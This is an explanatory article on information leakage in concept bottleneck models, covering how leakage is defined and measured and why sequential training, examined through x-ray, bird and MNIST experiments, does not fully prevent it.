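# Can Sequential Training, Extra Unsupervised Dimensions or Concept Whitening Prevent Leakage in Concept-Based Models?

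## Concept bottleneck models and what counts as leakage

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that predicts in two steps. It first estimates a set of concepts that people have named and labelled in advance, then computes its answer from those estimates alone. A CBM for bird photographs might estimate whether the wing is red and whether the beak is hooked, then predict the species from those estimates. CBMs are appealing because a person can read the estimates, see which ones drove the answer, and correct any that are wrong.

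Concept estimates often encode information beyond the concepts they are named for. The estimate for "red wing" may also encode the shape of the beak, or information about the species unrelated to wings. Researchers call this leakage, and they have tried to prevent it by training the concept part of the network before the task part, by adding extra unlabelled units, and by removing correlations between the concept units. Whether any of these methods works depends on what causes the leakage.

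### From image to concepts to label

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its present form. By 2009, some classifiers already identified faces and animals by first predicting human-chosen attributes, but ordinary networks, which go straight from pixels to answer, soon overtook them in accuracy.

Let x be the input image, c the list of k true concept values, and y the task label. The concept predictor g maps the image to estimated concepts, ĉ = g(x). The label predictor f takes only those estimates as input, not the image, and outputs a predicted label, ŷ = f(g(x)). Koh and colleagues build a concept bottleneck model by taking an ordinary network, resizing one of its layers to k units, and adding a training loss that trains each unit to predict its own concept.

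They tried this on two tasks. The first was identifying bird species from 11,788 photographs of 200 species, using 112 yes-or-no attributes for features such as wing colour and beak shape as concepts. The label predictor for this task was a single linear layer, so each species had one weight per concept. The second task was grading the severity of arthritis from 36,369 knee x-rays, using ten graded findings such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space as concepts.

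A much smaller bird task, with four equally common species, is enough to show most of what can go wrong. Species A has red wings and a hooked beak, B has red wings and a straight beak, C has brown wings and a hooked beak, and D has brown wings and a straight beak. The two concepts, "red wing" and "hooked beak", together determine the species.

### Independent, sequential and joint training

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of fitting f and g. In the table, L_C is the concept loss (how far the estimated concepts are from the true ones, summed over concepts), L_Y is the task loss, and Σ sums over the training examples. The x-ray error is the root mean square error on a severity scale from 0 to 3, and the bird error is the share of photographs assigned the wrong species.

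| Training | Objective | X-ray error | Bird error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | g minimises Σ L_C(g(x), c); separately, f minimises Σ L_Y(f(c), y) | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | g as above, then frozen; f minimises Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y) | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | f and g together minimise Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)] | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | f and g together minimise Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y) | 0.441 | 17.5% |

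Independent and sequential training produce the same concept predictor. They differ only in the label predictor's training inputs, which are the true concepts in independent training and the trained concept predictor's outputs in sequential training. In use, an independently trained model relies on predicted concepts, so its label predictor receives inputs unlike those it was trained on.

Of the three methods, only joint training uses the task loss to train g. The weight λ sets how much the concept loss counts. The joint model approaches the standard network as λ goes to zero and the sequential model as λ grows without limit. Koh and colleagues used λ = 1 for the x-rays and λ = 0.01 for the birds, so the loss on each bird attribute had a hundredth of the weight of the loss on the species.

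On the bird data, the joint model closed most of the gap to the standard network, which Koh and colleagues attribute to its freedom to modify the concepts to suit the task. That freedom is also roughly how leakage gets in. The usual scores did not reveal the leakage, since all three models got about 3% of the bird attributes wrong and the joint model did slightly better than the other two.

### Soft, logit and hard concepts

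For a yes-or-no concept, g produces an unbounded score ℓ, the logit. The sigmoid function, σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^−ℓ), converts that score into a probability between 0 and 1. A CBM with logit concepts passes ℓ itself to the label predictor, one with soft concepts passes the probability, and one with hard concepts passes only a zero or a one. The choice determines how much information besides the concept can reach the label predictor. A probability of 0.99 corresponds to a logit of about 4.6, and a probability of 0.999 to about 6.9. If two red-winged birds have those scores, a hard label predictor receives identical inputs for them, a soft one receives nearly identical inputs, and one that uses logits receives quite different inputs.

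Koh and colleagues passed logits in their sequential and joint bird models. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes the hard version, in which the label predictor learns from the true concept values, each zero or one. At prediction time, the model draws many lists of zeros and ones using the probabilities that g assigns, and averages the label predictor's answers over them.

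In an intervention, a user replaces a predicted concept with its true value, and the label predictor recomputes the label. The user sets the bit for a hard concept, or sets the probability to 0 or 1 for a soft one. On the x-rays, where the findings are graded numerically, Koh and colleagues replaced the predicted grades with the true ones, and correcting two findings cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

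Logits are hard to correct directly because the logit of a probability of exactly 1 is infinite. Koh and colleagues therefore set each unit to the 95th percentile of its values over the training images if the concept was present, and to the 5th if it was absent. They also trained a joint bird model whose label predictor took probabilities as input instead of logits. Before any correction, this model had a higher error than the logit version (22.4% compared with 19.9%), but corrections helped it more.

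*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) objects to the percentile method's assumption that a single value of the unit means "red wing". If the unit also encodes other things, there is no such value, because different red-winged birds produce different values and the percentile is an arbitrary choice among them.

### Two forms of leakage

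Mutual information, written I(A; B), is the amount by which learning B reduces uncertainty about A. It is zero only if A and B are independent. It is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In the four-species task, identifying the species takes two bits. The true wing colour provides one and the true beak shape provides the other. Wing colour and beak shape are independent, so the mutual information between them is zero.

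*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the two standard definitions of leakage. Let Cᵢ be the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ the model's representation of it, and Y the task label.

- Task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y). The representation tells more about the label than the concept does.
- Interconcept leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ). The representation tells more about some other concept than the concept does.

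Suppose the "red wing" unit outputs 0.99 for species A, 0.97 for B, 0.03 for C and 0.01 for D. All four outputs round to the correct value, so concept accuracy is perfect. But the output is also slightly higher for species with a hooked beak, so its exact value identifies the species. Both forms of leakage are present, because the output carries two bits about the label where wing colour carries one, and one bit about the beak where wing colour carries none.

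A representation is pure if it predicts the other concepts no better than the true value of its own concept does. This comparison matters because concepts can be correlated. If red-winged birds mostly had hooked beaks, a faithful wing unit would predict beak shape fairly well, and that should not count as impurity. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies this kind of comparison to pairs of predicted concepts and states that leakage is zero when the predictions "carry no information beyond the concept values".

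An excess is solid evidence of leakage. If the wing unit depended only on wing colour and random noise, it could not carry more information about the species than wing colour does, because processing a signal never adds information about its source. The absence of an excess is weaker evidence against leakage, because a unit could lose some of the information about the species that wing colour carries and gain an equal amount from the forest behind the bird.

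The relationship between concept scores can also leak information. Havasi and colleagues describe an animal classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail", which cats and dogs share. The concept predictor might score "fur" slightly higher than "tail" for cats and slightly lower for dogs. The label predictor can then tell the animals apart by comparing the two scores, even though the concepts themselves don't distinguish them. If the general level of both scores varies from image to image, either score alone carries almost no information about the animal, and a test that examines one concept at a time may miss the leakage.

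*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) defines task leakage over the whole bottleneck as I(Y; Ĉ | C), the information that the full set of predicted concepts gives about the label once the full set of true concepts is known. This measure detects the cat-and-dog code, but it differs from the concept-by-concept definition on the four species. There the true wing colour and beak shape already determine the label, so I(Y; Ĉ | C) is zero even though the wing unit also encodes beak shape. The concept-by-concept definition is therefore needed to check what each unit means, while task leakage shows whether the model uses anything outside its vocabulary.

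Such codes can lower the task loss by much more than they raise the concept loss. Lowering the probability of a concept that is present from 0.98 to 0.96 raises its log loss by about 0.02. Learning which of two equally likely animals is in the picture can lower the task loss by up to 0.69, the natural logarithm of two. When λ is well below 1, the increase in concept loss adds even less to the total loss.

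Almudévar and colleagues attribute leakage to the training objective. Minimizing the concept loss requires each unit to contain its concept, but doesn't require it to exclude everything else. In the extreme case, a unit could encode the entire image without increasing the loss. They therefore define leakage more broadly, to include any information about the image that the concepts do not account for, whether or not it helps with the task.

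All these definitions consider only the bottleneck, not the label predictor, so an independent and a sequential CBM with the same g leak by exactly the same amount. But only the sequential model's label predictor could have learned to use the leaked information, so that information can determine its predictions while going unused in the independent model.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, showed leakage without estimating mutual information. They jointly trained x-ray models with a single concept in the bottleneck and compared each with a model given that concept's true value. The models given true values had errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept, while the joint models, which used their own estimates, had errors between 0.44 and 0.50. An estimate of a concept should not predict the task better than its true value,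 so the joint models were passing other information through the bottleneck. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, found that soft concepts also leak more task information than hard ones in current designs, and complained that most evaluations still report only concept and task accuracy.

### Incomplete concept sets

Now suppose each of the four species comes in a yellow-legged and a black-legged form, and the task is to identify which of the eight forms a photograph shows. Leg colour is not one of the labelled concepts. The wing and beak concepts still supply two bits, but the label has three, and the third, leg colour, is visible in the photograph.

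A concept set is incomplete if I(Y; X | C) > 0, meaning that the input contains information about the label that the true concepts do not. Havasi and colleagues call the opposite case, I(Y; X | C) = 0, the Markovian assumption, and plain CBMs depend on it. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, define incompleteness as H(Y | C) > 0, meaning that the concepts leave some uncertainty about the label. The two conditions are equivalent when the image fully determines the label. They can differ when the label is partly random, because some uncertainty then remains even when the image is known.

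Incompleteness limits whole-bottleneck leakage. The model computes Ĉ from the image, so Ĉ cannot contain more information about the label than the image does, and I(Y; Ĉ | C) is at most I(Y; X | C). This limit is one bit in the yellow-leg task. It is zero when the concept set is complete, though individual units may still carry information about one another's concepts.

An incomplete concept set also gives a jointly trained model an incentive to leak. If the model's wing and beak scores encode only wing and beak, it has to guess the leg colour, which raises its task loss. It can avoid that loss by encoding leg colour in the wing score. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept sets are normally incomplete outside benchmarks, because labels are expensive and it is hard to know beforehand which concepts a task will need.

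### What leakage spoils

The first problem is that leakage makes the label predictor's weights misleading. In a clean model of the four species, the predictor has to use both concepts, but in the leaky one it can identify every species from the wing unit alone and give the beak no weight. A biologist who reads those weights will wrongly conclude that beak shape doesn't help distinguish these birds. The weight on "red wing" reflects how useful all the information in that unit is, not just the wing colour.

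*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example in which a model's score for "increased tremors" may predict Parkinson's disease very well even if the data show no strong link between tremors and the disease. Margeloiu and colleagues measured this distortion in their bird models. They compared each concept's contribution to the predicted species with its contribution in a model that received true concepts. The agreement (R², where 1 would be a perfect match) was 0.47 for sequential training and 0.24 for joint training.

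Leakage can also make a model's prediction worse after a user accurately corrects a concept. When a user confirms that a bird of species A has a red wing, the wing unit is set to 1, and the same correction on a bird of species B also sets it to 1. This removes the difference between 0.99 and 0.97, so a label predictor that relied on that difference can no longer use it to tell A from B. Havasi and colleagues describe this mechanism, and Almudévar and colleagues add that changing a unit may also insert wrong information about whatever else it encodes.

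In the original experiments, Koh and colleagues trained a joint x-ray model with λ = 0.01 instead of 1, and replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones slightly raised the error. Verghese and colleagues call this intervention harm and define it for any set S of corrected concepts as R_S − R_∅, where R_S is the expected task loss after the user has corrected the concepts in S and R_∅ is the loss with no corrections. The intervention is harmful when this difference is positive. They care most about small sets. A model may have hundreds of concepts, and a radiologist or birdwatcher will check only a few, so a guarantee that holds only when every concept has been corrected is of little practical use.

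Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can do this kind of damage but denies that it has to. A third common worry is that leaky models learn spurious shortcuts, but Espinosa Zarlenga points out that this applies to deep networks in general.

### Where the remedies locate the cause

Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) examined three remedies for leakage and found that none fully prevents it. Sequential training is based on the idea, proposed earlier by Margeloiu and colleagues, that leakage comes from the task's training signal, so a concept predictor that never receives that signal should learn only the concepts. Adding unsupervised dimensions, which are bottleneck units with no concept label, is based on the idea that leakage comes from a lack of room in the bottleneck. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) credits this idea to Sawada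 and Nakamura (2022). Concept whitening, a network layer that decorrelates its channels and aligns chosen axes with chosen concepts, is based on the idea that leakage comes from correlation between representations.

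## How leakage is measured

Concept accuracy can't show whether these remedies prevent leakage. It measures how often a predicted concept falls on the correct side of a threshold, usually 0.5, so it does not capture the exact value, in which the leaky wing unit encoded the species.

### Equal accuracy, unequal leakage

In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) selected pairs of CBMs that had nearly the same concept and task accuracy but behaved differently under intervention. They used three synthetic datasets whose concepts fully determine the label. TabularToy contains rows of numbers, dSprites contains small images of flat shapes, and 3dshapes contains images of coloured solids in a room.

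For each model they replaced every predicted concept with its true value and computed an intervention score:

S_int = A_ref − A_true

A_true is the accuracy of the model's own label predictor when given the true concepts. A_ref is the accuracy of another label predictor of the same design, trained from scratch on true concepts. Using A_ref as the benchmark excludes errors that occur because the label predictor is too simple for the task.

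| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | S_int |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | Soft, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| TabularToy | Logit, λ = 5 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
| dSprites | Logit, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| dSprites | Logit, λ = 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | Soft, λ = 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 3dshapes | Soft, λ = 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

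Both 3dshapes models predict the concepts and labels perfectly. A_ref on this dataset is 1, so a score of 0.674 means that the second model labels only about a third of the images correctly once it receives the true concepts. Its concept predictions were already on the right side of the threshold, so the intervention only replaced intermediate values with exact zeros and ones. The label predictor had depended on those intermediate values.

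The two 3dshapes models also had perfect concept AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a yes-or-no concept, AUC is the probability that a random image with the concept gets a higher score than a random image without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC is a finer measure than accuracy, but it still compares red-winged birds only with other birds, so differences among the red-winged birds do not affect it.

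### Five concepts in one number

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, constructed an extreme case. They generated 3,000 lists of five mildly correlated yes-or-no concepts and gave each list two soft representations. For the pure one, they drew each value at random from between 0.95 and 1 if the concept was present, and from between 0 and 0.05 if it was absent. For the impure one, they divided each range into 16 equal intervals, one for each combination of the other four concepts, and drew the value from the matching interval.

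Suppose the five concepts are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. For the first concept, the other four form the binary number 0110, which is six. Each interval is 0.05/16 = 0.003125 wide, so interval six, counting from zero, runs from 0.96875 to 0.971875, and the first unit might output 0.970. Someone who knows the code can tell that the first concept is present because 0.970 is above 0.5, and that the others are 0, 1, 1, 0 because it lies in interval six. A threshold of 0.5 gives the correct value for every concept, but all five concepts can also be recovered from any one of the five outputs.

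Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared two new impurity scores with four older scores from disentanglement learning, where the goal is to make each coordinate of a representation follow one independent factor in the data.

| Score | Better if | Pure | Impure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle impurity | lower | 4.69% | 22.58% |
| Niche impurity | lower | 66.25% | 72.36% |
| SAP | higher | 48.74% | 48.83% |
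| MIG | higher | 99.93% | 99.93% |
| R⁴ | higher | 99.95% | 99.95% |
| DCI disentanglement | higher | 99.99% | 99.50% |

Three of the older scores show no meaningful difference, and DCI falls by only half a percentage point. The failure of the mutual information gap (MIG) is surprising because mutual information should reflect the code. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in how mutual information is estimated, since the estimate is sensitive to its settings. For example, a histogram with bins 0.05 wide would put all 16 intervals into one bin.

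### Predicting one concept from another's unit

The oracle impurity score starts from a simple test. For every pair of concepts i and j, a small neural network learns to predict the true value of concept j from the model's representation of concept i. The AUC of that network on test data is entry (i, j) of a matrix π(ĉ, c). Repeating the procedure with the true value of concept i as the input gives a baseline matrix π(c, c), which records how well the concepts predict one another anyway. The score measures the distance between the two:

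OIS = (2/k) ‖π(ĉ, c) − π(c, c)‖_F

The norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the factor 2/k keeps the result between 0 and 1.

The score depends on how much the small networks decode. In the 16-interval example, one true concept predicts another with an AUC of about 0.58 through correlation alone. Decoding the intervals perfectly would raise this AUC to 1. A difference of 0.42 in all twenty off-diagonal entries gives a score of about 75%, more than three times the 22.58% that the networks produced. The networks had evidently learned only part of the code, although it is simple enough to describe in one sentence.

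Because the differences are squared, the score also rises when a unit predicts its own concept badly, and random errors in the AUCs raise it because they cannot cancel out. Parisini and colleagues, who take hard CBMs to be free of leakage by construction, found that hard CBMs scored above zero on every dataset they tried, at levels comparable to those of soft and logit models with substantial leakage. The score also varied widely when they recomputed it for the same model, since each computation trains new networks. Mahinpei and colleagues had reported weak leakage even through hard concepts, so some of the hard models' score could reflect real leakage. The score is still a poor guide for choosing between hard models and badly leaking ones, because it cannot separate them.

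The oracle score also measures only information about labelled concepts. In the bird task with yellow and black legs, a wing unit could encode leg colour perfectly without affecting the score, because leg colour is not a labelled concept and is unrelated to the wing and beak concepts.

The niche impurity score measures information about a concept that is spread over several units. For each concept, it excludes the units whose absolute correlation with the true concept exceeds a threshold β, and a classifier predicts the concept from the remaining units. The score is the classifier's AUC averaged over all concepts and over values of β from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 means that the remaining units don't help predict the concepts.

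This score has no baseline for correlations between the true concepts, so even the pure representation above scored 66%. Inaccurate concept prediction can also inflate it. If the wing unit has a correlation of 0.8 with true wing colour, it counts among the remaining units whenever β is above 0.8, and the classifier can then predict wing colour from the wing unit itself. Parisini and colleagues got high niche scores for hard CBMs on every dataset. Across their matched pairs, the score tended to fall as leakage rose.

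Both scores have still detected faults that concept accuracy missed. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained one CBM on ordinary dSprites images and another on images whose background colour matched the class 75% of the time. On ordinary test images, the two predicted the concepts about equally well, but the second predicted the labels poorly. Both of its impurity scores were higher, which fits the explanation that its concept units had also encoded the background.

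### Leakage scores from mutual information

Parisini and colleagues turned the two definitions of leakage into scores. Writing H for entropy, the amount of uncertainty in a variable, their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ; y)/H(y))

The interconcept leakage score (ICL) for concepts i and j is

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

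The overall CTL is the average over concepts, and the overall ICL is the average over pairs. Both lie between 0 and 1.

In the example of the four bird species, the species has an entropy of two bits. The leaky wing unit, with its four distinct outputs, carries both bits, while true wing colour carries one, so the unit's CTL is 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5. If the beak unit is clean, its CTL is zero and the average is 0.25. For ICL, the wing unit has an entropy of two bits, the beak unit has one, and they share one bit, which gives 1/√2, or about 0.71. Nothing is subtracted because true wing colour and beak shape are independent.

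ICL compares two predicted concepts with each other, whereas the definition of interconcept leakage compares a predicted concept with a true one. If both units encode the forest behind the bird, they share information and ICL rises, even if neither unit contains information about the other's concept. Like the concept-by-concept definition, CTL can miss the cat-and-dog code, as well as leakage that only offsets a loss of information about the concept.

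Parisini and colleagues estimate these quantities from the distances between neighbouring data points. Both scores stayed close to zero on hard CBMs. They tested whether the scores predict intervention failure by training 60 or 70 soft and logit CBMs on each of six datasets and correlating each leakage score with S_int. The six datasets are two versions of each synthetic dataset, one with weak or no correlation between the true concepts and one with strong correlation.

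| Dataset | Correlation between true concepts | CTL | ICL | Oracle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | weak | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| dSprites | none | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 3dshapes | none | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| TabularToy | strong | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites | strong | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes | strong | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

CTL correlates more strongly with intervention failure than the oracle score does on all six datasets. ICL does so on only three, although Parisini and colleagues write that both of their scores systematically outperform the oracle score. They also call the CTL correlation significant on every dataset, but its p-value on the strongly correlated TabularToy data is 0.059, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The evidence for CTL is therefore good, and stronger than the evidence for ICL. However, a score that detects leakage that interventions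 miss would do worse in this comparison, because detecting it would lower the score's correlation with S_int.

Parisini and colleagues count one model as leakier than another only if both its CTL and ICL scores are clearly higher, or if one is clearly higher and the other is about the same. If one score is clearly higher and the other clearly lower, they draw no conclusion.

### Measuring the whole bottleneck

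Makonnen and colleagues calculate their measure for the whole bottleneck as the difference between two uncertainties:

I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C)

Leakage can be estimated by training two classifiers. One predicts the label from the true concepts alone, and the other from both the true and predicted concepts. If the second has a lower log loss, the difference is the estimated leakage.

In most of their tests, they added a known amount of extra information to artificial "predicted concepts". The estimates generally fell as that amount fell, but they also depended on the type of classifier. XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, gave the steadiest results. Random forests, another tree-based method, often produced negative estimates, although mutual information cannot be negative. Negative estimates can arise because the two classifiers learn separately, and the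 one with more inputs may still predict worse. Only a preliminary experiment used the outputs of trained CBMs, and its data were also synthetic.

Makonnen and colleagues suggest dividing the estimate by I(Y; X | C), the most information the bottleneck could leak about the label. The ratio would show what share of the available extra information leaked and make datasets easier to compare. The ratio is undefined for a complete concept set, because that maximum is then zero.

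### Interventions and shuffled labels

An intervention tests the label predictor as well as the representation. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared a soft and a logit CBM with similar accuracy on dSprites. Correcting randomly chosen concepts raised the accuracy of the soft model and lowered that of the logit model, which also had the higher impurity scores. Because soft and logit models require different methods of correction, the researchers also compared two logit models whose label predictors differed in size. The model with the smaller label predictor got worse under intervention and again had the higher impurity scores.

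Parisini and colleagues describe intervention performance as a measure of leakage with "perfect specificity" but "poor sensitivity", meaning that a bad result always indicates leakage but a good result does not rule it out. The claim about bad results is slightly too strong, because a badly trained label predictor will also fall short of A_ref. This could happen in one setting from their own experiments, where TabularToy models trained with very heavy weight on the concept loss reached 90% task accuracy in only three of five runs.

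Good intervention results are even less informative for concept embedding models (CEMs), which represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number. A CEM uses the image to compute a "present" vector and an "absent" vector for each concept, then mixes them according to the concept's predicted probability. An intervention selects one of the two vectors, so if both contain information about the label, that information remains after the correction. Parisini and colleagues found that CEMs with severe leakage could have an S_int of zero.

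S_int also measures only what happens when a user corrects every concept. A model can do well on that test and still get worse after one or two corrections, the case that matters most to Verghese and colleagues.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) uses a simpler measure, the change in a model's accuracy when the true concepts replace all its predicted ones. A drop suggests that the label predictor relied on something other than the concept values. But the true concepts also correct the model's mistakes, and the gain from those corrections can hide a loss from leakage. S_int avoids this problem by comparing the corrected model with a label predictor trained on true concepts.

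Park's other test shuffles the concept labels across the training images and retrains the model. Each image then has another image's concept labels, so the labels keep their frequencies and correlations but are unrelated to the picture or its class. A model that predicts the class only through the meaning of its concepts should do no better than chance. Accuracy above chance, which Park found for one of the models tested, shows that task information can pass through units with meaningless names.

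The shuffled-label test shows what an architecture and training method can leak, but it measures this on a separate model trained with shuffled concept labels. With real labels, the same units can learn the concepts and may carry much less unrelated information. A high score is therefore a reason for concern about the method, but leakage in the model people will use still has to be measured separately.

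### Information present and information used

The impurity scores, CTL, ICL and the measure of Makonnen and colleagues all describe what someone could extract from a representation. A biologist needs this kind of score to check whether the wing unit means only "red wing". Checking whether the species prediction depends on leaked information requires a test of the label predictor.

*Measuring What Matters* gives an example of information that is present but hardly used. Its images show cartoon robots of two types. The type depends partly on whether a robot's feet are pointy or flat, but the concept set lists only the six foot shapes that appear in training. The test images include four new shapes, for which all six foot concepts are false, so the true concept labels do not show whether the new feet are pointy or flat.

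The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recover the missing information from the foot vectors of a trained CEM. A probe trained on robots with the new feet told pointy from flat with at least 99% accuracy, so the vectors contained the information. A probe trained on the original training robots and tested on the new feet had accuracies between 30% and 90% across four runs. This means that a predictor trained on the familiar shapes could not reliably read the information in the new ones. The CEM's label predictor, also trained only on the original robots, made little use of it. It correctly classified about 90% of robots with familiar feet and 71% to 83% of those with new feet.

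The opposite mismatch occurs when information reaches the label without passing through the concepts. An energy-based CBM in the same benchmark had a CTL of 0.0017 and an ICL of 0.0000, the lowest of four architectures. Until a user intervenes, however, this model predicts the label directly from an encoding of the image, so its label predictions do not depend on its concept predictions. Low leakage scores are therefore reassuring only if the model predicts the label solely from the concepts.

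Ordinary interventions both correct wrong concepts and discard everything else in the representation. *Measuring What Matters* separates these effects by replacing a model's concept scores with the same scores rounded to zero or one. No concept switches between yes and no, so any loss of accuracy must come from discarding the other information. For a CBM with concepts proposed by a language model and labelled automatically, this lowered accuracy by 7.8 percentage points on the robots concerned, and supplying the true concept labels lowered it by the same amount. Wrong concept values therefore could not explain the loss, which suggests that the label predictor relied on other information in the concept scores.

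Rounding can itself lower accuracy because it also removes genuine uncertainty. A probability of 0.6 may mean only that the robot's knees are hard to see, and a label predictor can legitimately treat it differently from a probability of 1. A CEM trained on the correct concepts lost 16.4 points when it received its own rounded predictions, but gained 18.0 points when it received the true values. The test is therefore most convincing when the true values also fail to help.

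## Sequential training: why a task-blind concept predictor still leaks

Sequential training leaves the design of a CBM unchanged and only finishes the concept predictor g before the label predictor f begins to learn. If this order of training prevented leakage, nobody would need extra units or special layers. The argument that it does has three premises:

- Leakage arises because extra information in the concept outputs lowers the task loss.
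- In sequential training, the task loss never affects g.
- Nothing else puts extra information into the outputs.

If all three claims were true, the outputs of g would carry only the information in the concepts. Experiments support the claim about the task loss, and the training procedure guarantees that this loss does not reach g. The argument fails because training on the concept loss alone still produces outputs that carry extra information.

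### Single-concept models with and without the task loss

Much of the early evidence that the task loss contributes to leakage came from x-ray models that Margeloiu and colleagues trained with a single concept in the bottleneck. Besides the joint models, they trained independent and sequential models for each of the ten concepts, with five random initialisations each. The table shows the models' errors averaged over the ten concepts.

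| Model | Average error | Concepts on which it beat the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Given the true concept | 0.69 | n/a |
| Independent | 0.68 | 6 of 10 |
| Sequential | 0.64 | 9 of 10 |
| Joint | 0.47 | 10 of 10 |

The joint models leaked heavily. Margeloiu and colleagues write that independent and sequential training does not reward models for putting information about the target into the concept layer, and that these models therefore perform similarly to the true concept.

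"Similar" understates the difference between the sequential models and the true concepts. The sequential models had a lower error than the true concept on nine of the ten concepts and the same error on the tenth. Their average advantage was about 0.05, and the standard deviations were all below 0.01. By the same reasoning as for the joint models, the sequential models also leaked, though their advantage was about a fifth as large as the joint models'.

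Even the independent models beat the true concept on six concepts, by 0.01 to 0.05. Their label predictors were trained only on true grades, so they could not have learned a code hidden in g's outputs. A likely explanation is that the true grades are whole numbers and g's estimates are not. An estimate of 1.6 can indicate a joint that lies between two grades, and a label predictor that has learned that severity rises with the grade can use that extra detail.

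Margeloiu and colleagues wanted a CBM to show which concepts matter for the target, predict the target from the concepts alone, and improve when a user corrects a concept. They concluded that joint and sequential training both fall short, and that independent training may be the only method that meets all three requirements. Mahinpei and colleagues later cited them for the broader suggestion that task-blind training of the concept predictor reduces leakage. This suggestion covers sequential as well as independent training, because both produce the same concept predictor g.

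### Reducing the influence of the task loss

In a joint model, the weight λ on the concept loss controls how much the task influences g. If the task loss were the only cause of leakage, raising λ should make it disappear.

Parisini and colleagues trained soft and logit CBMs at low, intermediate and high λ on their synthetic datasets and measured both of their leakage scores. Leakage fell as λ rose, which supports the claim that the task loss causes much of it. They illustrate the effect with a small version of TabularToy that has two concepts and a label that is positive if at least one of them is present. At λ = 0.01, the outputs for the first concept followed the label's distribution more closely than the concept's. At λ = 1, the outputs mostly followed the concept, but still clustered by the label and the other concept.

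However, as λ increased, leakage in each type of model levelled off at a minimum above zero. When λ was about 10 or higher, training sometimes failed to reach good task accuracy, and leakage sometimes rose again. This was clearest in the soft 3dshapes models, where leakage rose well above its minimum.

Parisini and colleagues attribute these failures to the concept loss outweighing the task loss. This explains the poor task accuracy better than it explains the leakage. Their leakage scores depend only on g's outputs, and a larger λ reduces the task's influence on g, so training should push g less towards encoding the label. The rise in these scores suggests that some of the leakage has another source.

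The minimum was also higher for logits than for probabilities on every dataset, and raising λ reduced leakage less in the logit models. At low λ, both kinds of model leaked heavily. A logit and its probability contain the same information in principle, but confident scores lie farther apart as logits. A label predictor can therefore use a code written in logits more easily, so creating one during joint training improves label prediction more.

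The task loss can also make g compensate for a label predictor that is too simple. Parisini and colleagues changed the labels in 3dshapes so that a linear label predictor could not compute them accurately from the concepts. Given the true concepts, such a predictor reached 85.9% accuracy. A joint soft CBM with the same kind of label predictor reached 99.8%, even at λ = 1, the highest value in their main 3dshapes experiments. Its concept outputs must have supplied what the label predictor could not compute from the true concepts. Sequential training prevents g from adapting to f because g's training ends before f's begins.

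A joint model approaches a sequential one as λ grows without limit, so a minimum above zero suggests that sequential models leak too. It does not prove this, because all the soft and logit models in these experiments were joint, and some task signal reached g at every λ. Mahinpei and colleagues removed that signal completely.

### Predicting parity from digits that never appear

Mahinpei and colleagues' best-known experiment uses MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The task is to decide whether a digit is odd or even, and the two concepts are "is 4" and "is 5". They removed every four and five from the training and test images, and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. The true value of both concepts is then zero for every image, so a label predictor that receives only these values can do no better than 50% accuracy.

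They trained g on the concepts, froze it, and trained f to predict parity from g's two probabilities. Both g and f were small networks with two hidden layers of 128 units. The label predictor f reached 69% accuracy on the test images.

To find out where the information came from, Mahinpei and colleagues compared g's outputs with the first principal component of the images, which is the direction in pixel space along which the images vary most. The correlation was −0.72 for "is 4" and −0.67 for "is 5". This component alone predicts parity with 86% accuracy. The two outputs therefore roughly encoded a feature that is useful for the task, although g was trained without parity labels.

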